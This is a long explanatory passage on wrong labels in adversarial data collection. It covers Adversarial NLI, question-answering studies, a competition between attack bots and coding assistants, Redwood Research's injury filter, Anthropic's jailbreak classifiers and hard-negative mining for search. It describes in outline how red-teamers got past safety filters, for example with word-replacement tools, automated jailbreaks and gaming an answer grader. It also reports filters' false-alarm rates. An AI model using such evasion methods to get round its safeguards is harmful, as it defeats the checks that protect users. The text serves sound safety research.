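Checkers confirmed about half of the apparent failures. The confirmed share fell after the first round, as expected if a better model leaves fewer real failures to find. The third round added news, fiction and other sources to the Wikipedia passages used in the first two. On that round's Wikipedia passages alone, the confirmed share was lower still, at 47%. Another possible cause of the fall is that writers had more tries from the second round on, which may have led to more doubtful examples. An unconfirmed label is not necessarily wrong, since some of these examples were ambiguous.

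Nie and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 in the three rounds, close to the 0.70 for SNLI, whose writers were not trying to fool a model. These figures cover only the development and test examples, which had already passed the check, so agreement on all the apparent failures must have been lower. A linguist who examined 500 development examples from each round flagged 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable.

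Training on the new data helped against this kind of attack. Adding all three rounds of data raised a RoBERTa model's accuracy from 54.0% to 73.8% on the first test set, from 24.2% to 48.9% on the second and from 22.4% to 44.4% on the third. Guessing would score 33%. The model's accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by less than half a percentage point.

Nie and colleagues also compared training on verified examples with training on the same number of unverified ones, and the verified examples were far more useful. This comparison does not isolate the value of checking, because the model had got the verified examples wrong and the unverified ones right.

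### Wrong labels and real disagreement

In one example from the second round, the context describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The hypothesis is that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat. The writer labeled this a contradiction, the model predicted entailment, and the three verifiers voted contradiction, neutral and contradiction, in that order. The writer's label stood, although the second verifier had thought the context left the question open.

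One example from the third round has a disputable label even though both verifiers agreed with the writer. The context says that Greg, answering a survey, "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing." The hypothesis replaces "all" with "some of". The writer and verifiers labelled the pair a contradiction, while the model answered entailment. The sentences conflict in everyday English, where "some" suggests "not all", but in logic the second follows from the first, because a man who gave all of the information also gave some of it. The dataset stores only "contradiction", so the model's answer counts as an error.

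*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses annotators' reasons to separate annotation errors from human label variation. A label chosen for an invalid reason is an error, while different labels chosen for valid reasons are human label variation. Annotators relabeled 500 MultiNLI examples and explained each label, producing 1,933 explanations, then judged whether each explanation supported its label. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), a later study using the data, reports that there were four annotators and that they also judged their own explanations. Both readings of the Greg example would probably pass this test. Adversarial NLI also collects writers' reasons, but its rule for accepting an example depends only on the labels.

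The test is hard to automate. GPT-4 was the best system that Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried, but it was worse than people at separating errors from variation.

A dataset can also store the distribution of annotators' answers instead of a single label. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) gathered 100 labels per example, including for SNLI and MultiNLI examples on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. According to *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), models trained on such distributions match people's judgements more closely and predict the single label more accurately. In an adversarial loop, the distribution would show when an answer counted as a model error is one that many people also give.

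Checking labels only where models disagree with them creates its own bias. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed all 46 cases in one dataset where the answers of two strong models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, differed from the annotators' labels. The annotators were wrong in a significant portion of them. Correcting those labels would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%, but the study called that conclusion premature because it had not looked for cases where the models and the annotators made the same mistake.

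### Whether the examples make better training data

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public web platform, initially for NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Confirmed failures ranged from 33% of examples for NLI to 44% for hate speech. The NLI figure is hard to reconcile with the 9.5% for Adversarial NLI, which supplied nearly all of the platform's 170,294 NLI examples. Safety researchers have used similar methods, for instance having contractors write attacks on a filter for violent text. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) used Dynabench for a public contest to find prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures, and independent annotators validated the entries.

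Kiela and colleagues estimated that an Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. They acknowledged that examples written to fool a model may differ from ordinary text and advised mixing them with ordinary data. Two controlled studies have since tested whether such examples are worth the extra cost.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran twenty rounds on ten passages. One group of workers wrote hypotheses without trying to fool a model, another tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. To reduce disputes, the researchers used only two labels, entailed and not entailed. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, and at least three other workers labelled each one without seeing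 the writer's label. The researchers kept an example if the first three agreed or, after two more votes, if four of the five did.

This check removed 30% of the hypotheses written without a model, 35% of those written against the fixed model and 37% of those written against the changing one. Most of the rejections were therefore not caused by trying to fool a model.

For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best accuracy on a separate test set written by NLI researchers. By the twentieth round, the model trained on data from the changing-model group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, despite having fewer training examples. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. The adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still judged them better value. The advantage was confined to the ten passages. On two outside test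 sets, the models from all three groups did about equally well, and no better than the model they had started from.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, found that training on adversarially collected questions lowered scores on ordinary tests. They randomly assigned workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either with a bonus for each question that fooled a model or without a model. For the comparison using BERT, they built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, matched passage by passage. The first held only questions that had fooled the model, the second a random selection from the same writers, and the third a random selection from the writers without a model. The table shows how often BERT gave exactly the stored answer after training on each set.

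| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled the model | Trained on random questions by the same writers | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial questions written against RoBERTa | 11.0% | 12.4% | 9.1% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 23.5% | 30.3% | 35.1% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 42.6% | 51.9% | 56.4% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 16.1% | 24.7% | 28.6% |

Training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training on adversarial ones on nine of twelve outside test sets. The questions that had fooled the model were the least useful on ordinary tests, and even on adversarial tests they usually did no better than a random selection of the same writers' questions.

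Wrong answers may be part of the reason. Validators checked only about 20% of the questions, and the researchers discarded a worker's output only if at least a fifth of the checked questions were wrong. Most questions therefore went into training unchecked, and selecting those that fooled the model would have raised the share with wrong answers. But the writers also changed what they asked. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT, presumably because the model was good at dates. The study cannot separate the effect of wrong answers from that of an unusual mix of questions.

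Mixing in ordinary data, as Kiela and colleagues advised, reduced the disadvantage of training on adversarial questions. When BERT also trained on 23,100 existing questions, it scored 31.7% on BioASQ with the successful adversarial questions and 38.8% with the new ordinary ones, a gap of 7 points instead of 12.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data, and models trained on ordinary data also did better in the early rounds of Wallace and colleagues' study. Wallace and colleagues checked every example and tested mainly on the passages their models had trained on. Neither study found that adversarial examples generally improve performance on unfamiliar, ordinary text.

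### Machine-written questions with replaced answers

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (Bartolo et al., 2021) uses a language model instead of people to write the questions. One program picks a likely answer from a passage, and a second, trained on human-written questions, writes a question to fit it. The label is the answer the question was meant to have.

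The generated questions often did not match their stored answers. The researchers read 30 questions from each version of the generator. In versions trained only on adversarial questions, 17% to 30% had a different answer from the stored one, compared with 10% for a version trained on ordinary questions and 7% for one trained on both. With samples this small, a single question shifts the percentage by more than 3 points, but the researchers also note that when the generator attempted complex questions, they tended not to match the stored answer.

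Six question-answering models that differ only in their random starting points then check each question's stored answer. If at least five models output the stored answer, the question is kept unchanged. Otherwise, if at least two output the same answer, that answer replaces the stored one. If no two answers match, the question is discarded. A stricter rule keeps a question only when all six models output the stored answer.

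The looser rule worked better. On human-written questions that had fooled RoBERTa, a model trained only on unfiltered machine-written questions scored 32.8 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer. The strict rule raised this to 40.3 with 250,188 questions, and the looser one to 44.6 with 528,694. Bartolo and colleagues attribute the difference to the strict rule discarding difficult questions that have a valid answer. Replacing labels would spoil hard examples in a reliably labelled set, but it can help here because the generator's labels were so often wrong. However, the six models have the same design and may make the same mistake, and two matching answers are enough for a wrong answer to become the label.

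In the final test, people tried to fool the finished models, and an expert checked each apparent success. People fooled a model trained on both human-written and machine-written questions 8.8% of the time, and one trained without the machine-written questions 17.6% of the time. The researchers also checked 50 questions that the models had answered correctly, and all 50 were valid. This supports the decision in Adversarial NLI to leave such examples unchecked, although a sample of 50 could easily miss an error rate of a few per cent.

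### Adversarial Arena: competing teams and disputed verdicts

*Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon competition that automated both the attack and the defence. Five university teams built attack bots that tried to obtain insecure code or help with cyberattacks, and five others built coding assistants from a model that Amazon supplied. In each of four tournaments, every attacker held 200 conversations of up to five exchanges with every defender. Between tournaments, the teams received the labelled results and improved their systems. The four tournaments produced 19,683 usable conversations.

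The scoring rules discouraged easy ways to win. An attacker's success rate counted for less if its successful attacks resembled one another. A defender could have won by refusing every request, so the organisers multiplied its success rate by (utility/100)⁴, where utility measures performance on harmless tasks. A defender with a utility of 80 therefore scored 41% of its success rate.

Labeling starts with a program that scans any Python code in the assistant's replies. If it reports a vulnerability, the attacker wins without human review. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that such programs raise false alarms, but they considered further checks infeasible. If the program finds nothing, three people with cybersecurity experience decide by majority vote whether the assistant complied with a malicious request.

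The experts often disagreed. Goyal and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.385 for the votes on 3,900 conversations. This is far below the roughly 0.7 of Adversarial NLI, although that figure covers only examples that had passed the check. The experts split more often when they ruled for the attacker. They decided 369 of the attackers' 593 wins (62%) by two votes to one, compared with 21% of the defenders' 3,307 wins. Language models would not necessarily be more consistent judges. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models labelling the safety dataset BeaverTails disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples.

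Goyal and colleagues point out that random errors can average out in the teams' rankings over many conversations, but that individual labels can still be wrong. These errors matter more when the conversations are used as training data. The researchers limited the damage by training only on the assistants' good replies. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small public model, on 9,942 conversations in which the program had found no vulnerable code, and its rate of secure code on a standard test rose from 72.6% to 86.0%. In a separate run, they used 13,336 conversations that the experts had judged free of malicious help, and the model's refusal rate for malicious requests rose from 57.1% to 73.9%.

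With this selection, a false alarm only removes a usable conversation, while a missed vulnerability or a wrong "safe" verdict teaches the model a bad reply. In 691 of the 3,900 conversations with reported votes, one of the three experts thought the assistant had complied, but the majority labelled the conversation safe. Goyal and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models only with the original, so the gains do not show whether training on the same number of ordinary safe replies would have worked as well.

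## Safety filters for text: retraining on the cases that got through

A safety filter is a classifier that checks a language model's replies, its users' requests, or both, and blocks text its developers have forbidden. Developers search for harmful text that gets past the filter, add it to the training data with the label "harmful", and retrain. A harmless text wrongly labelled harmful trains the filter to block similar harmless texts, while a harmful text wrongly labelled harmless trains it to let similar ones through. Because a good filter fails very rarely, wrong labels can outnumber its real failures even when they are a small share of all labels.

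### Redwood Research's injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to train a filter that, as far as its researchers could tell, would never fail. The task was deliberately simple. A language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and the filter had to reject any sentence that introduced or worsened a physical injury. The researchers meant this as practice for systems where one failure could be catastrophic and where people can check examples during training but not every output afterwards.

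Hired labellers decided what counted as an injury. A sentence qualified if, on its most natural reading, it described harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted too. Labellers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". The first filter trained on 166,210 story excerpts, about 10% of them injurious. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds, retraining as they went:

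1. Contractors wrote excerpts that they believed described an injury. They could submit one when the filter gave it less than a 5% probability of being injurious.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' excerpts, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the filter still accepted.
3. Contractors rewrote injurious excerpts with an editing tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower it.

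Labellers judged the results of every round without knowing where an excerpt had come from.

| Source of the examples | Number used for training | Share that people labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors without the tool | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Labellers confirmed fewer than half of the failures that contractors reported in the first round, much as in Adversarial NLI. Paraphrasing often removed the injury, so giving each paraphrase the original's label would have produced many wrong labels. Excerpts that labellers judged harmless stayed in the training data as harmless examples, so a false report could still become a correctly labelled example. The researchers treated "unsure" labels as injurious because they preferred false alarms to missed injuries.

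The researchers could tolerate false alarms because the story model could write another sentence. To set the threshold, they asked people to compare the quality of filtered and unfiltered sentences, then chose the strictest setting that barely reduced quality. The final filter blocked any sentence to which it gave more than a 0.18% probability of injury, and so rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences.

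Adversarial training made the filter harder to fool. With the editing tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original filter and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. On ordinary story excerpts, however, Ziegler and colleagues found no measurable improvement. Each filter missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of 100,033 excerpts. The researchers estimated that about 3.0 in 100,000 sentences the original filter passed described an injury, compared with 2.2 for the final filter, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely and both included zero.

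### When label errors outnumber failures

Suppose a filter accepts 100,000 sentences and three of them describe an injury. If labellers catch all three but also wrongly flag one in a thousand of the others, they report about 103 failures, of which about 100 are false. If the filter were retrained on these reports, about 97% of the new examples would have wrong labels.

Having two people label each sentence, with a third settling any disagreement, greatly reduces false reports if people make mistakes independently. At the same error rate of one in a thousand, the 100 false reports fall to about 0.3, because two people would have to mislabel the same sentence.

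Ziegler and colleagues used this procedure for their test set, and it seems to have worked on ordinary text. The final filter accepted roughly 73,000 sentences labelled harmless and only two labelled injurious. If one in a thousand harmless sentences had been wrongly labelled injurious, about 70 more would have counted as failures of the filter. The training labels were checked less, since 89% of the excerpts had only one labeller. The two labellers of the test set disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary excerpts. If each disagreement came from one person's mistake, a single labeller would be wrong about 0.2% of the time.

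Labels on the adversarial excerpts were much less certain. The project's labellers disagreed on 10.2% of them, about 26 times the rate for non-adversarial excerpts. Contractors had to keep an injury in the text while lowering the filter's score, so they hinted at injuries instead of describing them. The researchers also mistakenly left out the "unsure" option for the test set, so labellers answered "yes" to many borderline cases.

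Even the few failures on ordinary text were mostly debatable. Four sentences got past at least one version of the filter, and the researchers judged that only one clearly involved an injury. The final filter caught that sentence but missed two of the others. One said that a man had not looked well when the speaker last saw him, which could mean he was injured, ill or drunk. The other mentioned someone's past life, which implies a death. At failure rates this low, the measured rate depends heavily on how people label such cases.

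Mistakes in the other direction are harder to detect. If labellers overlooked 1% of the injuries in the test set, they would have labelled about 25 injurious sentences as harmless. If the filter accepted two of these, it would have twice as many failures as measured, and nobody would notice because the filter and the labels would agree.

### What the result did not show

Later in 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* concluded that the work had fallen well short of its aim and that the first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not lowered the rate of random failures or removed the worst ones. In about 40 minutes with the editing tool, one researcher produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The filter gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough for it to get through.

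The organisation blamed its instructions for some of this. Contractors were supposed to push the filter's score as low as they could while keeping the injury in the text, so they stayed close to the boundary of what counted as an injury. The training data therefore contained many ambiguous cases and few blatant ones. Rewarding contractors for obvious injuries might have produced more useful examples, and the labels would have been easier to agree on.

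The researchers had also updated the filter only once while collecting examples with the tool, which let contractors reuse tricks that worked. Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter learning to recognise the style of these attacks. If so, the doubled search time shows better resistance to this attack but is little evidence about resistance to others. The filter also had not learned the attack examples thoroughly. At a 50% threshold, it classed more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held back from training as harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious. The researchers attributed this to the model's small size. They did not take the project as evidence that adversarial training cannot work, because their own choices could explain the weak result.

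### Constitutional Classifiers: labels from the recipe

Redwood Research paid people to label every example. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead has a language model write examples of a specified kind, and the specification serves as the label. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) used this method to train filters against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give answers its developers have trained it to refuse. The main concern was universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. The attacker in these cases is the user, whereas AI agents can be hijacked by text they read.

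The method starts from a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For a chemical-weapons filter, the forbidden list includes scaling up the production of restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry. The training data then comes from these steps:

1. A language model that has not learned to refuse requests writes questions for each category on the lists.
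2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to the questions.
3. Another model removes any refusals that the first one produced by accident.
4. Further processing translates, rephrases or disguises the examples to make them more varied.
5. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers, which contractors supplied.

A question written for a forbidden category gets the label "harmful", and one written for a permitted category gets the label "harmless". Labeling this way takes little work, and developers can change what the filter blocks by editing the lists of categories and generating new data. But a label may be wrong if the writing model didn't follow its instructions, and it can also become wrong at step 4 if altering the text changes its meaning.

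Whether a label is correct also depends on the filter's rules. The chemical-weapons constitution lists phishing scams and computer viruses as permitted, because the filter is meant to block only chemical weapons. Requests for them are therefore correctly labeled "harmless", though most people would call them harmful. Filters built on models with earlier safety training did worse than filters built on a model without it, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that the earlier training had taught those models a broader idea of harm, which conflicted with the new labels.

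A smaller part of the data comes from an adversarial loop. A language model writes new attacks based on descriptions of known kinds, and other models judge whether each attack drew a harmful answer. Successful attacks serve as examples for later attempts and can be added to the training data, along with a similar number of harmless questions about the same dangerous topics. When Sharma and colleagues used this material, it made up less than 2% of the training examples.

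### Wrong labels and false alarms

Neither the 2025 paper nor its successor estimates how many training labels are wrong, but Sharma and colleagues describe several problems that wrong labels caused, mostly in the small adversarial part of the data.

Many of the automated attacks got an answer that did not address the forbidden question. Training on these "loosely-relevant" attacks lowered the filter's performance, and training on every attack that passed the first checks made the filter block too many harmless requests. The researchers therefore added a check in which a language model compares the answer an attack obtained with a direct answer to the forbidden question, and discards the attack if the two have too little in common.

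When Sharma and colleagues built their second set of filters, they left out all the data from automated attacks because many of its "benign" examples were too close to the forbidden categories. They advise developers to keep harmless questions away from the boundary between the two classes. This keeps the labels accurate, but a filter most needs to learn from the questions near that boundary. The recipe used to generate such questions cannot label them reliably, since a model asked to write an almost forbidden question may easily write a forbidden one.

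If a filter keeps blocking harmless questions on one topic, its training data may contain too few harmless texts on that topic, or harmless texts that were wrongly labelled "harmful" and never checked. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false alarms by adding wrongly blocked topics to the permitted list, generating new examples and retraining, which is in effect a search for hard examples among harmless requests.

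But false alarms have other causes. Redwood Research's filter rejected a quarter of harmless sentences mainly because its developers had chosen a very strict threshold. A filter may also be unable to interpret difficult text. Anthropic's chemical-weapons filter blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a test written for experts. Larger filters generally raised fewer false alarms on these tests while catching the same share of attacks, so the smaller ones probably couldn't interpret the harder questions. Wrong labels are a more likely explanation when false alarms persist in a larger filter trained on the same data.

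### One label for a whole conversation

The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), addresses another source of wrong labels. It keeps the method for generating data but changes the filters. One new component is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity as the model writes. The probe gives a new score after each token (a word or part of a word), so the system can stop a harmful answer midway. But the training data has only one label per conversation, so a conversation that begins innocently and turns harmful is labelled "harmful" throughout, which is wrong for its opening.

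Suppose two conversations have the same harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm during the opening, since the same words appear once with each label. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position a different weight:

loss for a conversation = Σ *w*ₜ × (loss at token *t*), where *w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z*/*τ*)

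Here *z*ₜ is the probe's score at token *t*, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and a high score means likely harm. The constant *τ*, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. In a conversation with only three positions, scored −4, −4 and 3, the first two would each get a weight of about 0.1% and the third 99.8%. The label "harmful" would therefore hardly affect the harmless opening. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm. The probe let through the most attacks when the researchers removed both the weighting and the averaging.

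The weighting relies on the conversation's overall label being correct. If the three-position conversation were harmful but labeled "harmless", nearly all of the penalty would fall on the passage the probe had correctly flagged.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried replacing the recipe's labels with probabilities predicted by a filter they had already trained, and the probe performed about equally well with either. If random label errors had done much harm, the predicted probabilities might have worked better, because a trained filter can average out scattered mistakes. The similar results therefore suggest that random errors did little harm here. The results are weaker evidence about systematic errors, which a filter trained on the recipe's labels can learn and reproduce in its predictions.

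### Refusals and red-teaming results

The first prototype, a filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A later filter with the same constitution refused about 1.74%. A narrower version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues had expanded the list of permitted content, generated more data and reset the thresholds, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better labels.

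People tested only the 44% prototype thoroughly. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. For the narrower chemical-weapons filter, the researchers relied on automated tests. The guarded model blocked more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% without the filter. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bug bounty for the first generation did find one universal jailbreak.

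Some of the successes in the prototype's test were doubtful. A language model graded each answer by counting how many expected facts it contained. The most successful participants mostly exploited this grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to include many of the expected facts. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores indicated. Retraining the filter on these reports without further checks would have taught it to block largely harmless material.

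In tests of the successor, participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. They tested four designs, including a rebuilt version of the original.

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
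|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Single filter that reads requests and replies together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, larger filter for suspicious cases | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe as the first stage | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

No one found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Some rows have only one or two vulnerabilities, so the differences among the three newer designs may be due to chance. Experts working outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design in the third row, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

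Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the original design refused only 0.073%, so most of the apparent drop did not come from the new design. The final version also refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it. Its main advantage was that it needed only about a fortieth of the computation of the single filter.

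### Release gates for retrained filters

Retraining on new failures can make a filter worse, so developers test each new version before they release it. In an October 2026 talk abstract published by the security conference organiser SecWest, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes a loop in which AI agents continually attack a live filter. Confirmed failures go into the next round of training, along with legitimate requests that the filter wrongly blocked. The retrained filter replaces the old one only if its recall (the share of harmful prompts it catches) does not fall and its false alarms stay within a set limit.

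The gate must test both recall and false alarms because a filter can achieve perfect recall by blocking everything, or avoid all false alarms by blocking nothing. The tests also respond to different label errors, since training on harmless texts labeled "harmful" tends to increase false alarms, while training on harmful texts labeled "harmless" tends to lower recall.

Resetting the threshold can hide this difference. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms below fixed limits, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on one set of real conversations. Under such a limit, a filter that has learned to block harmless texts gets a more lenient threshold, so its mistakes show up as missed attacks. When they left out the examples generated from the permitted list, the filter became much less robust, even though those examples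 were all harmless. A developer who sees recall fall at a fixed false-alarm rate should therefore check the labels of both classes.

A retrained filter may do better overall while becoming more vulnerable to one known type of attack, so Sharma and colleagues recommend testing each type separately. They also recommend testing on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues did this with a shadow deployment, in which the filter scored a month of live conversations without blocking any.

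Measuring very low error rates requires large tests. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 harmless conversations would contain only two or three false alarms on average, so a test of that size could easily miss a doubling of the rate. Recall is no easier to measure. Redwood Research's original and final filters each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, too few to compare the filters reliably. On live traffic, the share of requests refused only approximates the false-alarm rate, because some refusals are correct.

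A faulty filter can pass a gate whose test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. For example, if a recipe wrongly marks a group of harmless questions as harmful in both sets, a filter that blocks them will appear to have better recall. Bolloju's system uses an automated judge to check the labels of its generated prompts, but the judge may make the same errors as the generator. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic tests alone can tune a filter to a limited set of cases, and they recommend also having people attack the filter regularly.

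## Search models: hard negatives that turn out to be correct answers

A search model finds the passages in a large collection that answer a query. Developers train it on queries, each paired with a passage known to answer it (the positive) and several passages assumed not to (the negatives). The labels for a safety filter come from people or from a written recipe, but most negatives in search are labeled that way only because nobody has marked them as answers. Many of the hardest negatives, the ones that most resemble answers, do answer the query.

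### Why the most similar passages dominate training

The model converts each query and each passage into a list of numbers and scores a passage by how similar its list is to the query's. It can convert the passages in advance, so it can search millions of them quickly. Training reduces a contrastive loss, which compares the positive's score with the negatives' scores. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, give the standard form, called InfoNCE:

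loss = −log [ exp(*s*₊/*τ*) / ( exp(*s*₊/*τ*) + Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/*τ*) ) ]

Here *s*₊ is the positive's score, *s*ⱼ is the score of negative *j*, and *τ* is a constant that controls how much small differences in score matter. The loss is low when the positive scores well above every negative.

Each negative's share, *p*ⱼ, is its term, exp(*s*ⱼ/*τ*), divided by the whole denominator. The gradient of the loss with respect to *s*ⱼ is *p*ⱼ/*τ*, so training pushes each negative's score down in proportion to its share. Suppose *τ* is 0.05, the positive scores 0.80, and two negatives score 0.75 and 0.30. The negatives' shares are 27% and 0.003%, so training pushes the first down about 8,000 times as hard as the second.

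If the first negative is an unlabelled answer, that push trains the model to rank a correct answer lower. The push also gets stronger as the model scores the passage higher. At a score of 0.85, above the labelled positive, the passage's share would be 73%.

### Mining negatives with the current model

Randomly chosen passages make weak negatives because nearly all of them score low. Developers therefore mine hard negatives, which means searching the collection for high-scoring passages that nobody has labelled as answers. Early systems did this with BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, introduced ANCE, which mines with the model being trained:

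1. One group of processors trains the model. For each positive, it draws one negative at random from the top 200 results in a stored index of the collection.
2. Meanwhile, a second group takes a recent copy of the model and converts the whole collection again.
3. When the second group finishes, its new index replaces the old one, and training continues with harder negatives.

The index always lags behind the model because converting the collection once took about ten hours on a single processor. Even so, the negatives came to match the model's current mistakes. Xiong and colleagues measured the share of training negatives that were among the 100 passages the model most needed to tell apart from the answer. The share was 0% for random negatives and 15% for those from BM25. For ANCE, it began at 63% and rose to 100%.

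On MS MARCO, a set of questions from the Bing search engine, the model's average score was 26.1 when trained with random negatives, 29.9 with BM25 negatives and 33.0 with ANCE. The measure, MRR@10, gives a question 100 if the first correct passage is at the top of the results, 50 if it is second, 33 if it is third, and 0 if it is not in the top ten.

Mining negatives during training takes extra computation, so many developers avoid it. *NV-Retriever* (Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues, 2024) reports that most leading models used negatives that another model had mined beforehand. *Boosted Dense Retriever* (2021) describes an intermediate method, in which developers train a model, mine negatives with it, and then train a new model from scratch on those harder negatives. They repeat this until the results stop improving.

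### Answers that nobody labelled

MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages but only 1.1 labelled answers per question on average, because annotators looked at just a few search results for each. Qu, Ding and colleagues (*RocketQA*, 2020) read the top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 of the questions and found that about 70% were correct answers or highly relevant. One question was what the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon is called. The labelled answer was a passage about the Thompson test, and the top-ranked "negative" named the same test.

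Researchers call these mislabelled passages false negatives. They become more common among the mined passages as the model improves, just as wrong labels account for more of a classifier's apparent failures as it improves.

Qu and colleagues filtered out hard negatives that were likely to be correct answers, using a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and a passage together. This method is more accurate than comparing two separately computed lists of numbers, but too slow for searching millions of passages. They trained the cross-encoder on the existing labels and used it to score the search model's top results. They kept a passage as a hard negative only if it scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they checked a selection of the cross-encoder's confident decisions by hand, more than 90% were right.

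On MS MARCO, the search model scored 33.3 without hard negatives. Adding unfiltered hard negatives lowered its score to 26.0, while adding filtered ones raised it to 36.4.

Other systems have done well without a filter. ANCE had none, though it drew its negatives at random from the top 200 results, which may have diluted the false negatives. *Condenser* (2021) found that unfiltered mined negatives improved both a new model and an ordinary BERT model, contrary to the RocketQA result, and suggests that this was because its search model had mined better negatives. The damage evidently depends on how developers choose the negatives as well as on how many answers went unlabelled.

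### A threshold set by the known answer

Filtering takes less compute if it uses only the scores from mining. Some developers discard every candidate above a fixed score, but a fixed limit suits some queries better than others. With a limit of 0.70, a query whose known answer scores 0.60 could get a negative that scores 0.65, which the mining model ranks above the known answer.

Moreira and colleagues instead set the limit at 95% of the known answer's score. A negative must score below 0.76 if the known answer scores 0.80, and below 0.57 if the known answer scores 0.60. They compared the filters using nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a model for placing relevant passages high in its first ten results. Across 15 test sets, the average was 51.44 with no filter, 55.81 with a fixed limit and 60.55 with the relative one. Developers still use the 95% rule; *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026),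 for example, applies it to images of document pages.

The rule leaves many false negatives in place. Moreira and colleagues had a language model judge samples of the mined passages. When passages were mined without a filter, it judged 38.8% of the negatives for Natural Questions (a set of Google queries) and 47% of those for Stack Exchange to be relevant to the question. The new filters cut these shares by 57% and 50%, to roughly 17% and 24%. The rule must also discard some true hard negatives, since a passage can score close to the known answer and still be wrong.

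### Relabelling with a cascade of language models

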